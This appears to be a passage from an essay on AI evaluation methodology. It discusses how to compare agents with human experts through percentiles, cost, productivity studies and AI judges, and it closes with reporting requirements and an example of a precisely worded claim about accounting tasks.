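Some researchers prefer percentiles to averages. Anthropic has compared a model with the 75th percentile of the people Dyno tested, and the organizers of AgentDS turn ranks into scores. Percentiles describe the spread of ability, which an average doesn't show, but estimating them requires testing more people. Even with 57 randomly chosen professionals, an agent that beats three quarters of them could be anywhere from about the 63rd to the 85th percentile of the whole profession.

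METR favours comparing people and agents by cost, partly because researchers can tell models apart in fewer runs with continuous scores along a spending curve than with pass or fail results. But this requires an estimate of what people's progress costs. METR could make one for the speedrun because contestants had left two years of public records, and few research problems have such records.

A job's price can't replace that information, because it may have little to do with how hard the job is for an agent. OpenAI found no correlation between pay and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs. METR, which cites this result, doesn't know why.

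The best measure of whether AI is speeding up research might be the productivity of people who work with it. An agent could save every expert time even if it is worse than all of them, and one that is better than all of them could save little if its work takes long to check. But experiments that measure this accurately are hard to run.

The available substitute measures give different results. METR mentions self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and about twofold in a study of its own, both with strong warnings about interpreting them. Anthropic has also reported eight times as many merged lines of code, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

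A researcher also can't convert a time horizon into a productivity gain without knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest by hand. METR suggests getting these times from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools. The multi-reader design would help because each person works both with and without AI, so their general ability could cancel out. But someone who has spent a week on a research problem will remember the solution, so each person would have to do different tasks with and without AI, assigned at random.

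AI judges could replace some of the people whom researchers now pay to do timed tasks. METR is studying whether such judges can estimate how long a task would take a person. In the speedrun study, its judge estimated the work behind each record twice, from the whole contribution and from the separate changes within it. The two sets of estimates were closely correlated (0.88).

A judge's estimates can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. For record 46, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting, but the judge, working from the short piece of code that resulted, estimated about seven. A judge that sees only the finished work can easily miss the failed attempts behind it.

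Combining a judge's estimates with timed human work looks more promising than using judges alone. The judge would estimate the length of every task, and the researcher would time people on a random sample and use those times to correct the judge's other estimates. METR's correction for the speedrun came from six records, which left it uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. With 50 records and the same scatter, that factor would fall to about 1.2. The correction would hold only for tasks like those in the sample, so the researcher couldn't time people on just the short tasks and leave all the long ones to the judge.

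### What a claim should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists requirements for human baselines that would suit other fields just as well. Developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should describe the human test's conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. If the human result is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's, they should briefly explain the choice. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

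Researchers who make such a claim about long, open-ended tasks should also name the software around the model, say how many runs the agent made, and state whether the result is the average or the best of those runs. They should report the agent's and the experts' budgets in the same units, preferably both hours and dollars. They should also explain how they treated zeros, refusals and abandoned attempts, and how they chose the tasks. The margin of error should account for the choice of tasks and people as well as random variation between runs. Publishing each person's result on each task would let readers check the average.

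Jaffe and Sherburn set a good example when they write that TasteVal's multiplier always depends on the tasks, the computing budget, the Coder and the skill of their experts. A short claim can include most of this. The title of Mercor's study contains the words "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". In the text, Barton is more careful and limits the claim to well-defined tasks of medium length. A precise version could read:

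Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts at four simplified month-end accounting tasks, each in under ten minutes. Twelve licensed US accountants, who had five and a half years' experience on average and worked without AI, averaged about 37% on the same tasks. The highest human score was about 90%, and most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Four tasks are too few to show how Claude and accountants would compare on accounting work in general.

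Mercor could complete this statement by adding how it recruited and paid the accountants, whether they had a time limit, and what each scored on each task.
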